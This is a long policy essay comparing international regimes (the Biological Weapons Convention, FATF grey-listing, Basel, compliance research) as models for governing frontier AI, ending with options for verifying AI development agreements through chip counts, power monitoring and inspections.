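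Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* concludes that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret information. That seems right. Software might detect that a factory was buying far more bacterial nutrients than its declared output required, much like the clue that exposed Iraq. Someone would then need to inspect the factory, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so. About 40 per cent of members also file no declaration. And a government accused on the basis of the system's findings could easily say that the country that built the system had biased it.

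### The working group

Members took up verification again in 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group, which decides by consensus, was given 60 working days over four years and has used 55. In December 2025 it failed to finish its report, and members had to schedule three more weeks of talks.

The annual meeting that followed lasted one day instead of the planned three. The Trench reports that Russia blocked the agenda, but according to the draft official report, members adopted the agenda and could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Russia has objected since 2022 to how observers take part, so members have been unable to hold a full annual meeting.

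In February 2026 delegates were still split over whether every verification measure must be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). A mix of binding and voluntary measures would let willing countries start with voluntary visits. Those who want only binding measures see a risk that voluntary ones would replace a real inspection system. In August, 11 months after Trump's speech, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft. Most delegations broadly supported the text, and CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions.

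By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or in informal talks, on 93.5 per cent of the draft (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026), including nearly all of the passage on what future verification talks might cover. But delegates may withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and they have left some of the hardest subjects until last, including sanctions and whether future bodies must also work by consensus.

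Even if members agreed to the whole draft, it would not create inspectors. It would create one body to advise on science and another to organise help for poorer members, and it would leave compliance and verification to a further working group, which could consider legally binding measures, as negotiators were doing in 1995. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The current working group's last session opens in Geneva on 7 December, and the next review conference, in 2027, will decide what to do with the result.

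## The Financial Action Task Force, an enforced standard created by a G7 summit

The Biological Weapons Convention is binding law, but a member that breaks it faces few consequences. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) only issues recommendations for fighting money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income), but foreign experts check whether countries follow them, and a country that does badly can find it harder to deal with foreign banks.

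### From one summit to 200 jurisdictions

G7 leaders and the president of the European Commission set up FATF at their Paris summit in 1989 and asked it to examine how criminals laundered money and what governments were already doing about it, according to Latest Laws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. They included eight other countries from the start. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists Switzerland and Luxembourg among them. Both were banking centres that might otherwise have taken in money the other members turned away.

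The United States had a practical reason to want other countries to criminalize money laundering. It had already done so itself, and its banks would be at a disadvantage if others did not follow, as the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. A government considering safety rules for AI developers has much the same worry about acting alone.

FATF began with a one-year mandate. In April 1990 it issued 40 recommendations on the laws countries should adopt. It extended its work from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crime in 1996, and to terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks, according to *FATF*, a page from Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI.

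The task force has about 40 member countries and organisations, including the United States and China. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies and have promised to follow the same recommendations. Morse says the founders used some coercion to bring this about. The network now covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026), although the task force has never had a treaty or any legal power over them.

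The Task Force also had no penalties at first. Members relied on peer pressure and decided against blacklists. They first tried to enforce the recommendations with a public list in 2000, 11 years after the Paris summit. The present system dates from 2010.

### Onto the list and off it

The process starts with an evaluation. Experts, mostly from other governments and international organisations, read a country's laws and then visit. They grade the country on each of the 40 recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. They also judge how well its system works in practice, using 11 measures of effectiveness, so a government that passes a good law but doesn't apply it should lose marks. In the round of evaluations that began in late 2025, each country also receives a roadmap of improvements to make by a deadline.

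A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing. If it doesn't improve enough in the time it is given, FATF puts it on the "grey list" and agrees an action plan with it. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) lists 22 names for February, and later changes left 18 by the end of October. The "blacklist" has only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting transactions, but only for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

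Grey-listing does not forbid anything. It does not even require American banks to apply extra checks to every customer linked to a listed country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Banks often apply these checks anyway because their regulators penalize them for failing to catch money laundering. TD Bank, for example, paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties after it processed more than $400 million for a laundering network without promptly reporting it.

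Banks must look harder at risky customers, but the rules leave them to work out who is risky. Morse argues that the FATF list makes this easy, because banks can put it straight into their risk models. Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop dealing with it altogether. Local banks, which usually resist regulation, then ask their government for more of it. In the Philippines, the companies that handle migrants' payments home did the same.

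This is market accountability with regulators behind it. No regulator fines an AI company's customers for overlooking a broken pledge.

Côte d'Ivoire recently went through the whole process, from grey-listing to removal, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes. FATF put the country on the grey list on 25 October 2024 for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions. The government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. It tightened supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owned companies, and increased prosecutions.

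On 19 June 2026 FATF judged Côte d'Ivoire's reform plan substantially complete. Assessors then visited to check whether the reforms were working and would last, and FATF took the country off its list on 30 October, two years after listing it. Because of this visit, a country cannot get off the list just by saying it has made the reforms. Companies that report under the G7's Hiroshima Process face no such check.

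### How much listing costs a country

The largest estimate comes from two researchers at the International Monetary Fund. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had listed, between 2000 and 2017. Their model was, in simplified form:

capital inflows = α × listing + control variables + country average + error

The study estimates α, the change in inflows associated with listing. Many other things affect capital flows, such as American interest rates or a country's credit rating, so the study uses an algorithm to choose the relevant controls from 2,842 candidates. It counts the three quarters before and after each announcement as part of the event, because investors may anticipate it or react late.

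Inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around a listing, with a margin of error from about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. Only one in four developing countries in the data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate dropped to 4.8 per cent when only one quarter on each side of a listing was counted, so other events may explain part of the larger figure. Listings are also rare, and the quarters around them made up only 0.7 per cent of the data.

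Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when they compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions. That comparison better accounts for the possibility that listed countries were already in trouble. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost, probably because foreign banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

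Other researchers doubt that listing has any general effect. Morse estimated that it cut cross-border bank lending by about 15 per cent, but missing data left only ten listed countries in her sample. When the other researchers included all 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed, the estimated fall was 2.3 per cent, which they could not distinguish from zero. They think the list matters less to banks than people suppose, because banks use dozens of other lists and buy detailed information on individual customers.

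Listing probably costs some countries money, but the disagreement is too wide to say how much. Governments clearly expect it to be expensive, and one official compared the prospect of listing to a gun to the head. That expectation may be enough to make governments act.

The evidence on laws is stronger. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse concluded that listing significantly increased the number of countries that criminalized terrorist financing. In her later talk, she said that about 20 countries had strong laws against it in 2009 and more than 100 did in 2015. Listed countries were eight times more likely than others to adopt such a law. Nearly all of them had one within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries.

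Listed countries started with the weakest laws, so they had more to do, and FATF told them exactly what was missing. But the listed countries that relied most on cross-border banking moved fastest, as one would expect if they feared for their banks. Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed, moved more slowly than some listed countries.

### Good laws and dirty money

Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with the Task Force's recommendation to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked documents and field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

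Nobody has good figures on how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to tell whether FATF has reduced it. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse says they become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law on terrorist financing. She does not claim that the law is the cause, since a worried government may also be taking other measures. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern financial flows, not crime.

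FATF has responded by grading effectiveness as well as laws, and by giving effectiveness more weight in the current round. This is the right correction, although the grades so far are discouraging. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Only 51 of 149 jurisdictions largely complied with the cryptocurrency standard by April 2026, a slight improvement according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026).

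The system also burdens poor countries more than rich ones. A foreign bank earns little from a small, fragile economy and may leave when the checks become expensive, and people there then struggle to receive money from relatives abroad. Small countries also had little say in the rules. Morse mentions Fiji, which might reasonably ask why it needs elaborate laws against a crime that is rare there. One reply is that launderers look for the country with the weakest rules, so an exemption for small states would attract them. FATF conceded part of the point in October, when members agreed to tailor assessments for countries with little administrative capacity.

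FATF members also evaluate one another, which is the fairest reply to the charge of double standards. South Africa and Turkey, both members of FATF and the G20, were on the grey list in 2023. FATF published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the country largely or fully met 30 of the 40 recommendations and scored well on nine of the 11 measures of effectiveness. But the evaluators criticised it for exempting companies formed in the United States from a law on disclosing their owners, and for leaving lawyers, accountants and estate agents outside the main rules.

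The United States now has three years to correct the main failings, under closer follow-up than usual. Neither the United States nor Russia is on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026) reported that the February meeting again took no further action against Russia, which was on neither the grey list nor the black list after the October meeting.

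### Copying it for AI

Brookings cites FATF as a model for enforcing the standards that AI executives proposed at Évian. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) sets out a fuller version, in which an international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies or models, as meeting a minimum standard of AI oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

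One advantage of certifying countries is that each government would regulate its own developers, and the international body would only need to judge whether it did so properly. The import ban is harder to imagine in practice. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a car, and the ban would cover a growing share of trade as more firms use AI.

FATF relies on banks rather than customs officers to do the checking. For AI, the companies best placed to do this are those that sell chips or rent out computing power, since nobody can train a frontier model without them. Like banks, they would need a reason to take part, such as a law that fined them for serving a developer in a listed country without extra checks. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon both rent out computing power and develop models, so they would be checking their own competitors. Insurers and large corporate customers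 are more independent, but a developer could do without many of them.

Governments could withhold chips, computing power, finished models or access to their markets. Each would hurt, but as Miller argued about nuclear sanctions, a threat also needs a believable promise that good behaviour will end the penalty. Countries can see how Côte d'Ivoire got off the grey list, but China has no reason to think a good evaluation would get it American chips, because the United States restricts them partly to stay ahead.

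The United States and China matter most for frontier AI, and they would also be the hardest countries to list. FATF's members can threaten a small country because its banks need dollars and foreign partners, but foreign banks can hardly avoid the United States, since so much trade uses its currency. The problem would be worse for an AI list because most frontier models come from the United States and China, whereas dirty money passes through many countries, so a list that spares the most powerful can still do some good. If certified countries had to shun American AI, many would lose tools that their firms use every day, so they would probably certify the United States whatever its laws were. China could lose access to some markets, but it has a large one at home.

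A body that only evaluated countries, without listing them, would be easier to create and still worth having. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, yet the US Treasury takes part in FATF's meetings, and foreign experts have just published a report on the faults in American law. Other governments would learn far more from a comparable report on how the United States and China oversee frontier developers than they do from summit declarations. Such reports would have to be more frequent than FATF's, because its current round of evaluations will take nearly six years and developers replace their best models within months.

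Brookings' other precedent, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, began with central bank governors rather than a leaders' summit. The governors came from the Group of Ten, a slightly larger set of rich countries than the G7, and founded the committee in response to the failure of the West German bank Herstatt. The committee issued two sets of rules on bank capital before the 2008 crisis and a third, Basel III, afterwards. G20 leaders endorsed Basel III in 2010.

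The Basel Committee also has no legal power, but it works without a blacklist. Its members, mostly central banks and supervisors, agree on a standard and then apply it to banks they already regulate. Under this model, no outside body would need to punish the United States, because American regulators would enforce the standard at home. For frontier AI, however, the United States has mainly a few state laws and September's voluntary accord, so it would first have to create a national regulator with comparable powers.

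## Research on when commitments are kept, and whether AI commitments could be checked

FATF uses a public list to put pressure on countries, whereas the Basel Committee relies on its members to apply its rules at home. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about which approach suits international promises in general. Some think governments usually intend to keep their promises and sometimes need help doing so, while others think governments keep them mainly when they have promised little or would lose something by breaking them.

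### Good intentions or easy promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. A government need not sign, and long negotiations let it shape the text to suit its interests. Afterwards, its officials follow the rule out of routine, because reconsidering every decision takes time and anyone who proposes a breach has to win over colleagues. Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have proved this, and they illustrate the difficulty by asking how one would weigh the borders Iraq respected, such as those with Turkey and Jordan, against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

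Chayes and Chayes think governments usually fall short of their commitments because the wording is unclear, they lack capacity, or social and economic change takes time. For example, the word "periphery" in the ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars was open to argument. The Soviet Union put some radars about 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to build the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes accept that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear violation.

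The United States also interpreted the treaty for itself. In the 1980s a legal unit in the Pentagon checked each planned missile-defence test against its own detailed rules and found the tests lawful. The rules were secret, so Soviet lawyers could not examine them. The Seoul pledges give AI companies similar freedom over their own risk thresholds.

A government's capacity matters most when its promise concerns what companies and individuals do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but it needs laws, money and technical knowledge to regulate the power stations and drivers that emit sulphur dioxide. Promises about frontier AI are mostly like promises to cut sulphur dioxide, because companies train the models.

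If these explanations are right, punishment is usually the wrong remedy, and governments would do better to clarify the rules, share information and help one another. Ukraine's removal of its highly enriched uranium fits this view, since the removal depended on American help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that it reflects which treaties governments choose to write. Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. The paper compares this to a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts few mistakes at its concerts and decides that rehearsals were a waste of money. She has missed that the orchestra switched to easier music.

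Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By their count, the second SALT agreement allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The G7's high compliance scores for promoting quantum technology may likewise reflect what its members would have done anyway.

### Why a stricter promise needs a larger penalty

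Suppose two countries agree to limit the models their companies train. Each benefits from the other's restraint but would benefit more by cheating while the other complied. If one cheats for a year and the other finds out, the victim suspends the agreement for a time, and both lose its benefits. The numbers below are invented.

| | Loose limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit to each country if both comply | 2 | 6 |
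| Benefit from a year of cheating | 3 | 21 |
| Extra gain from cheating | 1 | 15 |
| Years of suspension needed to deter cheating | 1 | 3 |

Under the loose limit, a country that cheats gains 1 but loses 2 from a year's suspension. The strict limit is worth three times as much to both countries, but the extra gain from cheating is 15 times as large. A cheating country would lose only 12 from a two-year suspension, less than the 15 it would gain, so the victim has to threaten three years.

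This assumes that the victim always finds out. If it might not, cheating is unattractive only when:

extra gain from cheating < chance of detection × yearly benefit × years of suspension

If inspectors would catch only half of all cheating, the strict limit requires a threat of six years instead of three. Better inspections can therefore partly replace harsher penalties, but they deter nobody if the victim would not act on the findings.

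Downs and colleagues built a more realistic version using tariffs, in which both countries charge 100 per cent without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. Governments also care less about distant losses, so at the model's 5 per cent interest rate, losing a benefit forever is no worse than losing 19 periods' worth of it today.

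In this model, a penalty deters cheating only if it exceeds the cheater's gain, regardless of the harm to the victim. By that standard, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for breaking its frontier AI law is very small compared with what a leading developer can earn from a new AI model.

Trade agreements support the theory quite well. As governments agreed on stricter trade rules in the 1990s, they also made the penalties more automatic. Previously, a country could block a ruling against itself, but under the new World Trade Organization's rules, only a consensus of all members could stop one. The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s shows what may happen without enforcement. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced, a difference that is hard to explain by unclear wording or poor shipbuilding.

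The INF Treaty and START are hard for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both required deep cuts and neither set out penalties. They reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that Moscow might have made many of the cuts anyway. This may be true, but it lets them set aside the best evidence against their theory. A better answer might be that there was an informal penalty, since Washington could hold back the next agreement, as it did over Krasnoyarsk.

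Chayes and Chayes reasonably defend easy promises on the grounds that a vague agreement can be the start of more serious attention to a problem. But they acknowledge that good compliance may achieve nothing. Members of the international whaling convention fully observed its quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Neither theory fits the AI summits well, because governments there neither punished nor helped the companies that failed to publish a safety framework.

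### What evaluations of treaties found

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers.

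Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some results were the opposite of what the treaties intended. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

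*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement measures, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only part of a treaty's design that seemed to help outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better outcomes. That is discouraging for the G7's Hiroshima framework, which relies on transparency. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to do better, which is more encouraging for small groups such as the G7.

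Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This advice goes further than their evidence allows. They studied only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the American–Soviet agreements and political commitments like those of the AI summits. They also acknowledge that researchers may not have studied some treaties well enough to detect a benefit. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimates suggest that at least one security treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, restrains some states.

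The result on enforcement is also weak because governments may accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, so their compliance could be due to that intention rather than the penalties. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, but this doesn't clearly support Chayes and Chayes, because a country can answer a tariff with one of its own, whatever the treaty says.

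### Signing because one already complies

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. IMF members that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In data from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations, and the others did so in 76 per cent. The promise seems to have had an enormous effect.

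But countries had changed their behaviour before they signed. In roughly the four years before signature, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually urged a country to accept the article only after it had lifted most or all of its restrictions. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The two groups differ from the start, so comparing their health afterwards gives only weak evidence of the drug's effect.

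An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for differences that researchers could measure, and still found that countries bound by the article were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein also tried to correct for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as how committed a government is to liberal economic policy. After this correction, the promise itself seemed to do little to constrain governments.

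Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply to von Stein that a treaty can attract countries that already comply and still make them comply more. They also object to the strong assumptions in von Stein's statistical method. Part of their case seems right even without the statistics. If a government lifts its restrictions because it wants to sign, the treaty has changed its behaviour before it signs, and von Stein's comparison could miss this.

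The Seoul pledges present the same problem on a small scale, since Anthropic had published a safety framework before the first AI summit. Only twenty companies signed, and few similar companies refused, so a statistical comparison would be nearly useless. Outsiders can learn more by directly checking what each company does.

### What inspectors could learn about frontier AI

Much of this checking would need no scientific breakthrough, but companies and governments would have to give inspectors access. The table separates what inspectors could do today if they had access from what would need new equipment or laws.

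| Evidence | What it could show | Possible now, with access | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | Counting chips and checking identifiers | An international registry and tamper-evident chips |
| Electricity | Whether a site may be running undeclared chips | Reading meters and comparing totals | A reliable way to tell one kind of work from another |
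| Training runs | Whether someone trained a model above an agreed size | Reviewing records of use | Chips that can prove what they did |
| Model evaluations | Some of what a model can do | Testing a model the company supplies | Proof that it is the model in use |
| Staff reports | Secret projects and broken rules | Interviews and confidential reports | International legal protection for staff who report |

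*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors would count chips by checking each chip's unique identifier against a list. They might also need to check whether anyone had modified the chips. According to the paper, this is easy if the chips are made to show signs of tampering, so it is mainly difficult for chips without this feature.

*Measuring electricity.* The same paper proposes comparing the power a data centre uses with the amount its declared chips should need. If a company declares 100,000 chips that need 1.3 kilowatts each, including cooling, the site should use at most 130 megawatts. If the meter reads 150 megawatts, the extra 20 could run about 15,000 undeclared chips. But a measurement error of 5 per cent could hide 5,000 chips, and an operator could hide more by leaving declared chips idle.

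Power use may also help inspectors tell whether a site is developing models or running finished ones for customers, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Inspectors cannot tell from power use whether a new model is dangerous.

A government that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement would probably do it somewhere inspectors did not visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for undeclared data centres with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and social media. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites. At declared sites, they could compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms of chips. Satellites could detect a large building and its heat, but could not show what its computers were doing.

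*Checking training runs.* A chip count gives inspectors a useful upper limit on what a site could have trained:

calculations = number of chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ calculations as an emerging threshold for closer scrutiny. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 100,000 chips reach the threshold in about 29 days. A thousand chips would need almost eight years, so inspectors could reasonably ignore a site of that size. Inspectors in South Africa used similar reasoning when they worked out how much uranium the country's enrichment plant could have produced.

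For a larger site, inspectors need to know how the owner used the chips. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was calculating. This would protect commercial secrets, but a missed answer could still have an innocent explanation.

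Stronger proof would need changes to the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to prevent large-scale AI training, combines inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and control mechanisms on chips, including some that engineers would add to existing chips. The treaty's governing council could then switch chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance.

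Where even these measures fell short, owners would have to turn their chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is computing. But owners would have to leave very expensive equipment idle because no good test of its use existed yet, and few governments would accept this unless they thought the danger extreme.

Government institutes already test some models, with the companies' cooperation. Belfield suggests testing during training as well as afterwards, and perhaps giving evaluators the model's weights. A test can show that a model is able to help someone make a weapon, but if the model fails to help, the testers may only have prompted it badly. A company could also change the model after the test or submit a different version, unless inspectors could match the tested copy to the one in use.

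Employees could help check commitments because they may know why a company started a training run and whether managers ignored a warning, neither of which a power meter can show. Defectors exposed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Staff reports need no new technology, but an employee may see only part of a project, misunderstand it or hold a grudge. A secret military project would also be much harder to report on safely than a commercial one.

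### How far AI resembles nuclear material

The materials for frontier AI are in some ways easier to control than those for nuclear weapons. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of product under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. He expects that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Such a site would be hard to hide, and there would be few of them to inspect.

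This advantage depends on developers continuing to need huge numbers of chips in one place. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites or to build equally capable models with far less computing power. A limit based on the number of calculations could then cover fewer and fewer of the models that worry governments.

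The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker once a model has been trained. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the store's accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, much as taking a sample of germs leaves the rest of the culture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors may easily confirm that a data centre can prevent the theft of chips, but that protecting weights requires much stronger security, which is harder to verify.

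Private ownership also makes inspections harder. A government can agree to inspections of its own missile bases, but it may need new laws before inspectors can enter a company's data centre. The company might use the same chips to train a new model and to serve paying customers, so an inspection could interrupt its business or expose its trade secrets. Chemical weapons inspectors visit commercial plants despite similar worries, but a chemical plant rarely has secrets that the host government considers vital to competition with a rival power.

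Inspection agencies have also tended to develop slowly. The IAEA's first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Developers went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in only about four years, and Belfield says GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2.

### An atomic agency or a non-proliferation treaty for AI

In 2023 several academics, companies and political leaders, including António Guterres, called for an international agency for AI similar to the IAEA. Belfield turned the slogan into a plan. His agency would set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI. This differs from the plan of Trager and colleagues, whose organisation would mainly judge whether governments regulate properly. Belfield would build the agency gradually:

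1. National safety institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share their methods and results.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on common safeguards.
4. The agency compares what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, and tries out remote checks on chips.
5. Auditors visit data centres.

Belfield would add a treaty on advanced chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the best chips. This would give governments a reason to accept inspections, much as the nuclear treaty offered civil technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

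Belfield answers three objections, one of which is that governments do not agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA. In 2024 he saw considerable agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security, and he expected model tests to supply better evidence. He was partly right, since Washington and Beijing have since agreed to discuss the risks. But accepting that a danger exists commits a government to much less than accepting foreign inspectors does. The summits at Paris and Delhi also moved away from common safeguards, so the plan has stalled at its third step.

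Critics also say that AI is software, which inspectors cannot count or seal. Belfield replies that training needs expensive equipment and a lot of energy, both of which inspectors can monitor. This reply is convincing for training, but such monitoring would do little to track a model that somebody has already copied.

Belfield considers the IAEA remarkably successful, contrary to the remaining objection that it has failed. The record in North Korea mostly supports him, because governments were more at fault there than inspectors. An AI agency could do its job as well as the IAEA and, like the IAEA, be unable to make the Security Council act.

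A more serious difficulty is that the nuclear treaty mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on it because its inspectors would go mostly to other countries' reactors. An AI agency would be of little use unless it inspected the United States and China first. A treaty that exempted them might stop smaller countries from training dangerous models, but it would not cover most of the companies now training frontier models.

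The offer of chips is also unlikely to win over China, because Belfield would build his treaty on existing American export controls. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors include several Chinese companies and state research institutes, says such controls have reduced the room for cooperation and proposes a framework centred on the United Nations instead.

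The United States and China could start much smaller, perhaps with a trial at one data centre in each country. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors spent years watching the gates of one factory on each side. In the trial, inspectors could count chips and read the electricity meter without seeing any model, and engineers from both countries would learn how often the figures failed to match for innocent reasons.
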